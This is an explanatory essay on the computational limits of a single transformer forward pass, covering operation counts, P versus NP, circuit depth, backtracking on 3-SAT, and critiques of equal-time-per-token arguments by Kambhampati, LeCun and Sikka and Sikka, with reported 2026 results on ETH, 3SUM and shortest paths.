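# Complexity theory and the limits of a single forward pass: can fixed-time neural inference solve problems that need search?

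## Forward passes, running time and search

Computational complexity theory studies how the time, memory or hardware needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, produces each piece of its output with a fixed sequence of arithmetic, and the amount of arithmetic depends on how much text it reads. Many problems, such as drawing up a timetable or finding a proof, seem to require search, which means trying full or partial solutions until one passes a test or none remain. Search can take far longer on one problem than on another that looks almost the same when written down. Some researchers conclude from this mismatch that a transformer cannot solve hard problems in a single run.

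### What a forward pass computes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, designed the transformer for machine translation, and the language models that followed kept its main parts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, write out the whole computation of such a model in seven lines. In words, it goes like this:

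1. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of d numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The number d is the width of the model.
2. The vectors go through a stack of L layers. Each layer has an attention step and then a feed-forward step, and each step adds its result to the vectors it received.
3. From the last token's final vector the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The scores become probabilities, and these determine the next token.

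Attention moves information between tokens. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to get a "query", a "key" and a "value". It then compares each token's query with its own key and the key of every earlier token, by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. The softmax function turns these sums into weights that add up to one, and the token receives the weighted average of the corresponding values. The feed-forward step works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, sets negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by another matrix.

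A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, and it yields one new token. To produce a longer answer, the model appends the token to the text and runs again. Training sets the numbers in the matrices (the "weights"), which then stay the same for every input.

### What a pass costs

Multiplying a vector of d numbers by a d × d matrix takes d² multiplications. A layer does this a handful of times for each of the N input tokens, so the total is proportional to Nd². Comparing queries with keys takes d multiplications for each of about N² pairs of tokens, or about N²d, and averaging the values takes about N²d more. Softmax handles only one number per pair, so it adds little. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) works through the attention step one matrix product at a time and derives the same two terms. The feed-forward step adds another term proportional to Nd².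 Up to constant factors, a layer therefore takes N²d + Nd² operations, and a forward pass through L layers takes L times as many.

The constants determine which term dominates. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) counts the operations per token for a transformer of standard proportions. Over N tokens, the total is 24Nd² + 2N²d for each layer. The two terms are equal when N is twelve times d. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, where d is 512, that happens at 6,144 tokens, and below that length most of the operations come from multiplying by the weights. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) repeats the count for newer designs, in which several queries share one key and one value, and finds an expression of the same form with different constants.

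The formula does not depend on what the tokens mean. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, counted the operations used by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and found that every 17-token prompt took exactly 109,243,372,873. One prompt asked for an explanation of renewable energy, and another for a number that satisfies a quadratic equation. The total is about 6.4 billion operations per token, or roughly two for each of the model's approximately three billion weights, as the count by Kaplan and colleagues predicts for short inputs.

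This kind of computation is fixed-time inference, because the number of operations depends on the architecture and the length of the input, not on how hard the question is. The number is fixed only for a given input length. With d = 512, one layer needs about 7.3 billion operations for 1,000 tokens and about 165 billion for 10,000, which is nearly 23 times as many operations for ten times the text.

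A pass can be measured by its total operations or by its number of serial steps, meaning operations that cannot start until an earlier one has finished. The hardware can process all N tokens in a layer at the same time, but each layer has to wait for the one before it. Vaswani and colleagues presented this parallelism as an advantage of their design. An attention layer needs a constant number of serial steps, while a layer of a recurrent network, the main alternative at the time, needs on the order of N because it reads tokens one after another. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 96 layers and a text of 32,768 tokens. Counting one step per layer, the model takes 96 steps to process the text in one pass, as happens in training, but 3,145,728 steps to write it, because writing needs a pass for each token.

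### Worst case, P and NP

Complexity theory measures an algorithm's running time as a function of the input length n, the number of symbols needed to write the problem down. Inputs of the same length can take very different times, so theorists usually use the worst case. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, defines the running time T(n) as the largest number of steps the algorithm takes on any input of length n. A single slow input is therefore enough to make T(n) large, even if the algorithm is fast on all the others.

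Complexity theory is concerned with how T(n) grows. T(n) = O(g(n)) means that T(n) never exceeds some constant multiple of g(n), so constant factors drop out. At n = 10, n³ is 1,000 and 2ⁿ is 1,024, but at n = 60, n³ is 216,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10¹⁸. Such asymptotic statements describe the trend over all input lengths but don't determine T(n) at any particular length.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, which Cook defines as at most nᵏ + k steps on any input of length n, for some fixed number k. Theorists commonly treat P as the class of problems that are solvable in practice. Cook notes that the match is imperfect, since a program that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps could never finish even at n = 10.

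NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof, called a certificate, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, 7 is a certificate that 91 is composite, because one division confirms that 7 is a factor. The definition does not specify how to find a certificate, and it does not guarantee a short proof of a "no". Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. The P versus NP question asks whether the two classes are equal, and it remains open.

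3-SAT is the standard example of a problem in NP. Its ingredients are variables that can be true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation (written ¬), and a clause joins three literals with "or" (written ∨). A formula is a list of clauses, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Cook's own example has four clauses:

(P ∨ Q ∨ R), (¬P ∨ Q ∨ ¬R), (P ∨ ¬Q ∨ S), (¬P ∨ ¬R ∨ ¬S)

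Setting P and Q to true and R and S to false makes all four true, so the answer is yes, and that assignment is the certificate. Anyone with a fast procedure for the yes-or-no question can also find a solution quickly, by fixing the variables one at a time and checking after each whether the answer is still yes.

3-SAT is also NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that a polynomial-time procedure can translate any problem in NP into a 3-SAT formula with the same answer. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore put all of NP in P, and nobody has found one. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes an algorithm from OpenAI that is much faster than any known before. For n variables, its running time is roughly 2 raised to a power of order n·log log n/√(log n), which grows more slowly than 2 raised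 to any fixed fraction of n but faster than every polynomial.

### Circuits, size and depth

A Boolean circuit is a better model of a forward pass than a general algorithm, which can loop any number of times. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes "and", "or" or "not" on its input bits. It has no loops, so signals run from the inputs to the output once. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

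Suppose a circuit has to check whether eight bits are all 1, using two-input AND gates. It can combine the first two bits, then combine the result with the third bit, and so on down a chain. This takes seven gates, and each gate after the first needs the previous gate's output, so the depth is seven. The circuit can instead combine the bits in pairs, then combine the four results in pairs, and then combine the final two. This also takes seven gates, but the depth is only three. Both arrangements have the same size, which measures total work. Depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another, even with enough hardware to run every ready gate at once.

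Liu and colleagues illustrate the same difference with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many blanks independently of one another, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others, so the solver has to work through a long chain of deductions. Many easy puzzles together may take as much work as one hard one, but extra helpers would speed up only the easy ones.

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for all input lengths takes a family of circuits, one per length. Li and colleagues cite a classical result that an algorithm running in T steps can be converted into circuits with on the order of T·log T gates. A circuit evaluates every gate whether the input is easy or hard, and in this respect it resembles a forward pass. A trained transformer also has a fixed number of layers, which limits the serial steps in a forward pass regardless of input length. The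 complexity class TC0 covers what circuits of constant depth can do with a polynomial number of gates, when a gate may have any number of inputs and may also take a majority vote, which gives 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

### Backtracking on two formulas

Backtracking, the basic search method for 3-SAT, sets one variable at a time and simplifies the formula after each choice. As Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) describe in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, this simplification removes every clause that is already true and deletes every false literal from the clauses that remain. If a clause loses all its literals, the current choices cannot lead to a solution, and the search goes back to the latest variable whose other value it has not tried.

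Here are six clauses on three variables:

(a ∨ b ∨ ¬c), (a ∨ ¬b ∨ c), (a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c), (¬a ∨ b ∨ c), (¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬c), (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c)

Formula E consists of these six clauses and (a ∨ b ∨ c). Formula H consists of the same six clauses and (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c). The search assigns the variables in alphabetical order and tries true before false.

On formula E, setting a to true satisfies four clauses and leaves (b ∨ c), (b ∨ ¬c) and (¬b ∨ c). Setting b to true leaves only (c), and setting c to true satisfies it. The search sets three variables and never backtracks.

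The search on formula H starts the same way, but when a and b are true, the remaining clauses are (c) and (¬c), and no value of c satisfies both. The full search runs as follows.

| a | b | c | Clause with no literals left |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c) |
| true | true | false | (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c) |
| true | false | true | (¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬c) |
| true | false | false | (¬a ∨ b ∨ c) |
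| false | true | true | (a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c) |
| false | true | false | (a ∨ ¬b ∨ c) |
| false | false | true | (a ∨ b ∨ ¬c) |
| false | false | false | none: every clause is true |

On formula H, the search hits seven dead ends before it finds the solution and sets a variable 14 times, compared with three times for formula E. Each clause on a, b and c rules out exactly one of the eight possible assignments, so both formulas have exactly one solution. The search happens to reach formula E's solution at the start and formula H's at the end.

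Some of this difficulty comes from the search method. H would be easy and E hard for a search that tries false before true. Unit propagation, a refinement that sets a literal to true as soon as it is the only one left in its clause, cuts the dead ends on H from seven to three. But adding (a ∨ b ∨ c) to H leaves no solution. Plain backtracking then hits eight dead ends in any order, because it must rule out every assignment before it can answer "no".

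Three variables have only eight possible assignments, but n variables have 2ⁿ, which is more than 10¹⁵ at n = 50. A search that always guesses correctly still needs at most n settings, one per variable. Pan and colleagues built a transformer that carries out a backtracking search by writing its steps as tokens, and proved that it never needs more than p·2ᵖ⁺¹ tokens for p variables. On the random formulas they sampled, the longest run stayed within 8p·2^(0.08p) tokens. For 20 variables, the proven limit is about 42 million tokens and the observed limit is about 485.

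A transformer can be given formula E or H and asked for the value of a in the solution as its next token. A common file format writes each clause as three signed numbers and a zero, so E and H are both 28 symbols long. If each symbol is one token, both formulas pass through the same layers and require the same number of operations, but the correct answer is "true" for E and "false" for H. On longer formulas, the number of operations in a pass grows as N²d + Nd², while the number of dead ends can double with each new variable. It is not obvious how a network could answer correctly on hard formulas with no more computation than it uses on easy ones of the same length.

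## The argument from equal time per token

Several researchers have turned this mismatch into an argument that language models cannot solve hard problems, and some of them conclude that the models cannot reason at all. Most versions share this core:

1. The amount of computation in a forward pass depends on the architecture and the length of the input, not on how hard the question is.
2. Some questions need more computation than a forward pass contains.
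3. A system that does less computation than a question needs cannot answer it reliably, although it may be right by luck or from memory.
4. Therefore, a language model cannot reliably answer those questions in a single forward pass.

Premise 1 is correct for a standard transformer. Premise 3 is close to true by definition, as long as "needs" means that every possible method takes that much computation. Most of the difficulty is in premise 2, because it is easy to confuse what a question needs with what the obvious method takes. Adding up the numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes 999 additions, but multiplying 1,000 by 1,001 and halving the result gives the same total in two operations. Proving that a model can't answer a question with a fixed amount of computation requires ruling out every such shortcut.

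Equal time per token is a limitation only if the fixed amount of computation is too small for the hardest input. A processor can multiply any two 64-bit numbers correctly in the same number of clock cycles. A programmer can also make any algorithm with a known worst-case running time take equally long on all inputs of the same length, by having it idle whenever it finishes early.

A stronger version of the argument, found in online discussion, treats the work per token as constant. On this view, if a model could answer computationally hard questions, such as the result of scrambling a text 500 times, then every problem would be solvable in constant time, which is false. But a model accepts inputs only up to a maximum length, and its work grows with the length. Answering every question of up to 1,000 tokens correctly would imply nothing about longer ones. Multiplying two 3 × 3 matrices takes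 only 27 multiplications, so if a model with billions of operations per token gets the product wrong, a shortage of operations doesn't explain the error.

### Guessing at constant speed

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, makes this argument using the speed of a model's answers in *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?* (2024). One of his examples is undecidable problems, which no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. A language model takes constant time per token, so it answers an undecidable question as fast as one that needs only a fixed number of steps, with no guarantee that either answer is correct. He infers that a task's complexity doesn't affect the model's ability to guess an answer.

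A companion paper, Kambhampati's *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), argues that instead of searching, the models do "approximate retrieval", in which they rebuild a likely continuation word by word from patterns in their training text. He grants that training on solved planning problems may improve the guesses, but holds that this only turns planning into a memory task.

His group tested the idea on Blocks World, a standard planning exercise in which a hand moves blocks one at a time to build specified stacks. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 produced a correct plan for 206 of 600 problems. The researchers then kept the rules but changed the words, so that "pick up" became "attack" and "put down" became "succumb". GPT-4 solved 26 of the 600 problems with these words and 12 with random names. Conventional planning programs still work after such changes, and all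 five people who tried one of the renamed problems solved it.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 relied heavily on familiar wording, but weak evidence for the argument from equal time, because renaming the actions doesn't change how much search a problem needs. If GPT-4 had enough computation to solve 206 of the problems under their usual names, a shortage of computation cannot explain why it solved only 26 under the new ones. The model also wrote out each plan over many tokens, so the test did not isolate a single forward pass.

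Any program that always stops must get some instances of an undecidable problem wrong, however long it runs. A model's quick reply to an undecidable question shows that its speed doesn't indicate how hard the question is, but not that the model is guessing when it answers a question that some algorithm can settle within the available time.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as solving a problem. Kambhampati asks for a procedure with a guarantee, and he doesn't accept a shortcut as reasoning unless the system can establish that the shortcut is correct. By that standard, a network that was right 999 times in 1,000 might still be guessing. Someone else might care only about how often the answers are right, and the fact that every token takes equal time doesn't show how accurate the guesses can get.

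Kambhampati applies the same standard to checking. Proposed solutions to problems in NP are easy to check, but he argues that this helps only algorithms that actually carry out the check, and that a model that guesses solutions will also guess whether they are correct. In two studies from his laboratory, performance got worse when GPT-4 criticised its own answers, partly because it rejected correct ones. He recommends using a language model to propose plans and an external program to verify them.

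### LeCun's case for optimisation

Yann LeCun draws a different conclusion from the same premise. He wants to replace the forward pass with a process that can run longer on harder questions. In *Energy-Based Learning* (2021), he observed that feed-forward networks take a finite number of steps to produce an output, and asked what happens when a problem requires a complex computation. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he applied the point to language models and concluded that their constant number of computational steps between input and output gives them "weak representational power".

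He gave the fullest statement in an interview the same month, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He said that the computation behind an answer is the size of the network multiplied by the number of tokens in the answer, whether the question is simple, complicated or impossible to decide. People, by contrast, spend more time on harder problems. LeCun borrows the psychologists' terms "System 1", for what people do without deliberation, and "System 2", for deliberate planning, and places language models in System 1.

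In his alternative, a network takes a question and a proposed answer and computes a single number, the "energy", which is low when the answer fits the question. To answer a question, the system starts from some internal representation of an answer and changes it step by step to lower the energy. Because the representation consists of continuous numbers, the system can use calculus to find the direction in which the energy falls fastest. A simpler network turns the result into words only at the end. The system could take a few steps on an easy question and many on a hard one.

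In the slides for *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (2025), LeCun writes that feed-forward computation "is insufficient" and that every computational problem can be reduced to optimisation. 3-SAT, for example, can be reduced by defining the energy of an assignment as the number of clauses it makes false. A formula then has a solution exactly when its lowest energy is zero. But the reduction does not make the problem easier. In formula H, each of the seven wrong assignments makes exactly one clause false, so all seven have energy 1. The energy therefore does not guide a search that flips one variable at a time until the search is one flip away from the solution. Similarly, descent in a continuous space can stop where no small change helps, even though a much better answer lies elsewhere.

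LeCun does not claim otherwise. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he gives the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route that visits every city in a group once and returns to the start, as an example of an intractable search. Optimisation lets a system vary how much computation it uses, which is useful even if nothing is strictly impossible for a forward pass. A fixed-time system has to be large enough for the hardest question it should answer, and it then uses the same amount of computation on easy ones. This argument is about efficiency and depends only on premise 1.

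He also limits the claim to what he calls a "pure" language model. Systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best do search, he tells Manyika, though in a primitive way. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, nevertheless puts agents based on language models in System 1, with no reasoning, in the same slides that grant that AI can write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad. (LeCun has a separate argument that errors compound as an answer gets longer, which does not depend on the amount of computation.)

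### The Sikka theorem

Kambhampati and LeCun leave premise 2 informal. Varin Sikka and his father Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, tried to prove it. Their paper attracted little notice until the magazine *Wired* featured it in early 2026. In *The Math on AI Agents Doesn't Add Up*, Briefly's excerpt from that coverage, Vishal Sikka says "There is no way they can be reliable" of AI agents, which are systems that use language models to carry out tasks with little supervision. Landymore reported the result for the website Futurism under the headline *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, which goes well beyond the paper. Sikka and Sikka limit their claim to tasks above a certain complexity, and they write that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities".

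Their theorem is that when a prompt of N tokens contains a task "of complexity O(n³) or higher", where n is less than N, a language model, or an agent built on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". They assume that the model performs about N²d operations, where d is its width, and argue that it cannot correctly complete a task that requires more.

The N²d budget is too low for short prompts because it leaves out the Nd² operations for multiplying by the weights. For 17 tokens, N²d is less than three million even if d is 10,000. A hundred layers would bring the total to less than 300 million, far below the 109 billion operations that Sikka and Sikka measured.

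The inequality also fails for many of the tasks the theorem covers. With a prompt of N = 1,000 tokens and a width of d = 512, N²d is 512 million, or 800³, so a task that takes n³ steps exceeds the budget only if n is greater than 800. If N is no larger than d, a cubic task with n below N never exceeds the budget.

Another difficulty is that N²d is the amount of computation needed to produce one token, whereas the theorem is about the whole response. On the forum Lobsters, a user called hwayne raised this objection to Sikka and Sikka by comparing a language model to a processor, which does a constant amount of work in each clock cycle but can still sort a list because it runs for many cycles. Sikka and Sikka discuss models that write out long reasoning before they answer, and say they don't believe these escape the limit. Even as a claim about a single forward pass, the theorem has a gap in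 its proof.

### What the time hierarchy theorem proves

The proof rests on the time hierarchy theorem, which goes back to work by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in 1965. Roughly, it states that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. In its modern form, if t₂(n) grows faster than t₁(n) multiplied by its own logarithm, then some yes-or-no problem is solvable in time t₂(n) but not in time t₁(n). (The theorem also requires that a computer can work out t₂(n) itself within that time, which holds for all the usual functions.)

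The standard proof constructs such a problem. Its inputs are the texts of computer programs. A procedure finds the correct answer for each program by running it on its own text for up to t₂(n) steps and reversing whatever answer it gives. Suppose some faster program solved this problem within t₁(n) steps. When the input is that program's own text, the procedure has time to run it to the end and then gives the opposite answer, so the faster program is wrong about this input. The extra logarithm allows for the overhead of running one program inside another. The overhead might still be too large for short texts, but a programmer can always lengthen a program with instructions that do nothing.

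The theorem therefore guarantees that harder problems exist, and its proof constructs an artificial one about programs run on their own code. It does not show that any particular task, such as planning a route or multiplying matrices, is among the harder problems. That would take a separate proof that every algorithm for the task needs more than the given time, and such proofs are rare for problems of practical interest. Sikka and Sikka move from the existence of hard problems to "the ones in our examples above" without giving such a proof.

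The argument also jumps from failing to solve a problem to giving a wrong answer. In complexity theory, an algorithm solves a problem only if it is right on every input. A model can fail to meet that standard and still answer most prompts correctly, or decline to answer the ones it cannot handle. Sikka and Sikka acknowledge that a model may "accidentally be correct", but they count such answers as hallucinations too, which makes "unavoidably hallucinate" a much weaker claim than it sounds.

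They also give an argument that doesn't use the hierarchy theorem. If the model is told to carry out a task that involves more operations than it performs, then in one sense it must fail, because it can't carry out every operation. But most users care about the answer. If the instruction is to start at zero and add one a trillion times, the answer is a trillion, and nobody has to do the additions to know it.

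The paper's first example shows the same confusion. Listing every string of k tokens from a set of n takes any computer at least nᵏ steps, because the list has nᵏ entries. Sikka and Sikka add that a model also cannot compute the number of such strings. But that number is nᵏ, which repeated squaring computes quickly. For example, 2¹⁰⁰ takes eight multiplications.

### Multiplying matrices

Their second example is multiplying two n × n matrices. The textbook method takes n³ multiplications, n for each of the n² entries in the product, and Sikka and Sikka treat this as more than a model can do. But n is the number of rows, not the length of the prompt, which has at least 2n² tokens because it contains every entry of both matrices. For a prompt of N tokens, the textbook method takes at most about N^1.5 multiplications, which is less than N² even before the factor d.

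Multiplying two 100 × 100 matrices by the standard method takes a million multiplications. The prompt has at least 20,000 tokens, and with d = 512 the formula N²d gives about 205 billion operations, some 200,000 times as many as the task needs. The model would also write out the product over many passes, and each entry needs only 100 multiplications.

Sikka and Sikka say the model fails when the matrix dimensions exceed the size of its vocabulary, but vocabulary size doesn't affect how much arithmetic a layer can do. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each matrix would have 2.5 billion entries, far too many for the one-million-token context windows the paper mentions. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm, another of their examples, has the same problem. It finds the shortest paths between all pairs of n places in about n³ steps, but its input is a table of n² distances. Both tasks also have faster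 methods than the textbook ones, so n³ is not a lower bound for either.

### Checking a route through 20 cities

Sikka and Sikka also argue that one agent cannot verify another's work, because checking a solution takes at least as long as finding it. As hwayne pointed out, this is false in general, with NP-complete problems as the standard counterexample. It is false even for matrix multiplication. One can test whether C is the product of two n × n matrices A and B by multiplying B by a random column of zeros and ones, multiplying A by the result, and comparing this with C times the same column. The test takes about 3n² multiplications instead of n³, and it detects a wrong C at least half the time. With twenty independent repetitions, the chance of missing an error is less than one in a million.

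The paper's example of verification, the travelling salesman problem, is better chosen than this objection implies. One addition per city is enough to check that a route is shorter than 1,000 kilometres, but not that it is the shortest possible route. Finding a single shorter route would prove that it isn't the shortest, whereas nobody knows of a kind of short proof that works in every case where it is.

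Sikka and Sikka claim that without bounds or approximations, the checker has to compare the route with all (n − 1)!/2 alternatives. For 20 cities that is 19!/2, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. But Michael Held and Richard Karp published an exact algorithm in 1962 that needs far fewer steps. For each set of cities and each city in that set, it records the length of the shortest path that leaves the starting city, visits the whole set and ends at the chosen city. It starts with sets of one city and moves on to larger sets. To find the shortest path through five cities that ends at city X, it looks up the shortest path through the other four for each possible last city, adds the leg to X, and keeps the shortest result. Because it has already solved the smaller sets, it doesn't have to reconsider the order of the earlier cities.

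The algorithm records at most n·2ⁿ entries, and each takes at most n steps, so the total is at most n²·2ⁿ steps. For 20 cities this is 400 × 1,048,576, or about 4.2 × 10⁸. The claimed route is the shortest if its length equals the minimum the algorithm finds.

| Quantity | Number |
|---|---|
| Routes to compare by brute force, 20 cities | 6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Steps of the Held–Karp algorithm, 20 cities | 4.2 × 10⁸ |
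| Operations in one forward pass on 17 tokens, as Sikka and Sikka measured | 1.09 × 10¹¹ |

One pass of this three-billion-parameter model therefore uses about 260 times as many operations as the algorithm needs. The real margin is wider, because a prompt for 20 cities must list 190 distances. At 6.4 billion operations per token, a pass over 190 tokens uses about 2,900 times as many operations as Held–Karp.

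The algorithm's operation count grows exponentially with the number of cities, and if each distance takes one token, it exceeds the forward pass's count from 32 cities onward. Even then, the comparison rules out only this algorithm, and a proof of impossibility would have to cover every algorithm. At 20 cities, the operation count gives no reason to think that a forward pass can't do the task.

It gives no reason to think that the model can do it either. The operations in a forward pass are mostly multiplications by fixed weights in a fixed order, and a programmer cannot rearrange them to suit the task. Serial depth is one possible obstacle. Held–Karp can process all sets of the same size at once, but it must finish the sets of nine cities before starting on those of ten. With 20 cities it goes through 19 sizes, and each takes several steps of adding and comparing. The number of sizes grows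 with the number of cities, but the number of layers doesn't. Joining half-routes would take fewer rounds but more operations, so an argument that depth limits the model also has to cover every method.

Storage could also be an obstacle. At its largest stage, the algorithm keeps 923,780 path lengths. If a model stored one number per path length, each of the 190 tokens would have to carry almost 4,900 numbers from one layer to the next.

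Even if some setting of the weights carries out the whole calculation, training still has to find it, and training on ordinary text does little to push the network toward exact route planning. GPT-4's failures on the renamed blocks look more like a failure to learn the calculation than a shortage of operations.

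## What P versus NP implies, and which assumptions still stand

The time hierarchy theorem could not give Sikka and Sikka a lower bound for any particular task. Other versions of the argument rely on P versus NP, which does apply to particular tasks. 3-SAT, for example, has no polynomial-time algorithm if P ≠ NP. A conclusion about neural networks follows from this, but it is much narrower than the claim that a forward pass cannot replace search.

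### The deduction

Suppose a program takes a 3-SAT formula, measures its length, builds a neural network for inputs of that length, runs the network on the formula and prints the answer. Suppose also that:

1. building the network, including choosing its weights, takes polynomial time in the length of the formula;
2. running the network takes polynomial time;
3. the answer is correct for every formula of every length.

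The whole program is then a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT. Since 3-SAT is NP-complete, it follows that P = NP. So if P ≠ NP, no such program exists.

Transformers easily meet the second condition. A forward pass through L layers of width d takes about L(N²d + Nd²) operations for N tokens. Even if L and d both grow in proportion to N, the total is about 2N⁴, which is a polynomial. Each operation is also fast, unless the values have an enormous number of digits.

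A finished model that accepts inputs of every length meets the first condition, because the program can store its weights. A program could also train a new network for each length, but then the time spent labelling the examples and training on them counts, so labelling them by exhaustive search would break the condition. The deduction doesn't cover networks designed separately for each length with no fast general method for constructing them. Ruling those out takes a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

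### How far it reaches

The deduction applies to any polynomial-time program, whether or not it contains a neural network. If P ≠ NP, a conventional 3-SAT solver that stops after n¹⁰ steps, where n is the length of the formula, also fails on some formulas. So does a language model that writes n³ tokens before it answers, because n³ forward passes still take polynomial time. The same is true of LeCun's proposed system if it lowers the energy for a polynomial number of steps, and of Kambhampati's combination of a model and a verifier if they alternate for a polynomial number of rounds. P ≠ NP therefore gives no reason to prefer any of these to a single forward pass.

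The conclusion also covers only exact answers in the worst case. If P ≠ NP, the network must be wrong about some formulas at infinitely many lengths, since otherwise a finite table could correct all its errors. But we can't tell from this which formulas those are, and nobody has proved from P ≠ NP alone that they are common.

P ≠ NP also does not imply that search must take longer on some inputs than on others of the same length. An algorithm that always tests all 2ⁿ assignments to n variables is never wrong and takes equally long on all formulas of the same size, and its only problem is that it takes too long. The deduction therefore does not use the contrast between a fixed-time pass and a variable-time search, which is where the argument started.

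A proof that P = NP wouldn't show that a fixed-size network can solve search problems in a single forward pass. Suppose the fastest possible algorithm for 3-SAT took n¹⁰⁰ steps. P would equal NP, but a transformer of fixed width and depth would still fail on long formulas, because the number of operations it performs grows only with the square of the input length.

### Upper and lower bounds

To prove that a network can't solve a problem, one needs an upper bound on how much of a resource the network uses and a lower bound on how much of that resource the problem requires. The upper bound for a transformer is fairly easy to get by counting its operations or serial steps.

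A lower bound is hard to prove because it must cover every possible algorithm, so researchers usually settle for a conditional result. They find a reduction, a fast procedure that translates problem A into problem B, so that any fast algorithm for B would also solve A quickly. If A is hard, as they believe, then B is hard too. The deduction about 3-SAT is also conditional because it assumes P ≠ NP, which has not been proved.

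P ≠ NP only separates polynomial running times from faster-growing ones. It doesn't imply that a task takes N² steps rather than N^1.5, or that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Researchers who wanted conclusions this precise had to make stronger assumptions, and in October 2026 several of the assumptions they favoured turned out to be false.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that, for some fixed c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case on formulas with n variables. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) extends this to k-SAT, where each clause has k literals. Under SETH, for every ε > 0 there is a clause length k for which no algorithm runs in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. As clauses get longer, the best possible running time therefore approaches that of trying all 2ⁿ assignments. SETH implies ETH, and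 ETH implies P ≠ NP, but neither converse is known to hold.

The OpenAI algorithm that refuted ETH handles k-SAT for every fixed k, so it refutes SETH as well. As Fortnow reports on Computational Complexity, its running time for n variables and m clauses is

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n·log log n/√(log n)),

and it can even count the solutions. Anthropic published its own refutation soon afterwards, and other researchers have simplified the proof since. John D. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, points to an 18-page version by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

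The exponent is smaller than cn for every c once n is large enough, which suffices for a refutation. But the ratio of the exponent to n shrinks very slowly. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would be exactly n at n = 65,536, as bad as trying every assignment, and would not drop to n/2 until n = 2²⁵⁶.

Fortnow adds that the algorithm doesn't speed up NP problems in general. The best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities, and those for Subset Sum, which asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a target, take about 2^(n/2). Translating either problem into 3-SAT doesn't help, because the formula has too many variables. For example, a natural translation of the travelling salesman problem has a variable for each pairing of a city with a position in the route, so at least n² variables. Even a 3-SAT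 algorithm that took only 2^(v/100) steps for v variables would then need at least 2^(n²/100), which is more than 2ⁿ for any n above 100. According to Fortnow, subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(v^o(1)) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of v. The new algorithm is much slower than that.

Weaker versions of ETH could therefore still hold. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Bill Gasarch suggests conjecturing that, for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) discusses a "Weak ETH", under which no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(O(n^(1−ε))) steps for any fixed ε > 0, and notes that the refutation of ordinary ETH doesn't settle whether this weaker version is true.

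### Sums of three numbers and shortest paths

Two other conjectures, about problems in P, were disproved earlier the same month. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook algorithm takes about n² steps. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm solves all-pairs shortest paths in about n³ steps. After decades without a substantial improvement, many researchers assumed that no algorithm could reduce either exponent.

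Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, presented algorithms that do, which Anthropic's Claude had discovered.

| Problem | Conjectured minimum time | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT with n variables | 2^(cn) for some c > 0 | 2^O(n·log log n/√(log n)) |
| 3SUM with n numbers | about n² | n^1.9992 |
| All-pairs shortest paths with n places | about n³ | n^2.9995 |

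The gains are tiny in practice. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than two per cent below n², before counting constant factors. But the conjectures were that the exponents could not be lowered at all, so even these gains refute them. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) have since found a different method, described in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*. Their method also refutes the corresponding conjecture about sums of k numbers for every odd k.

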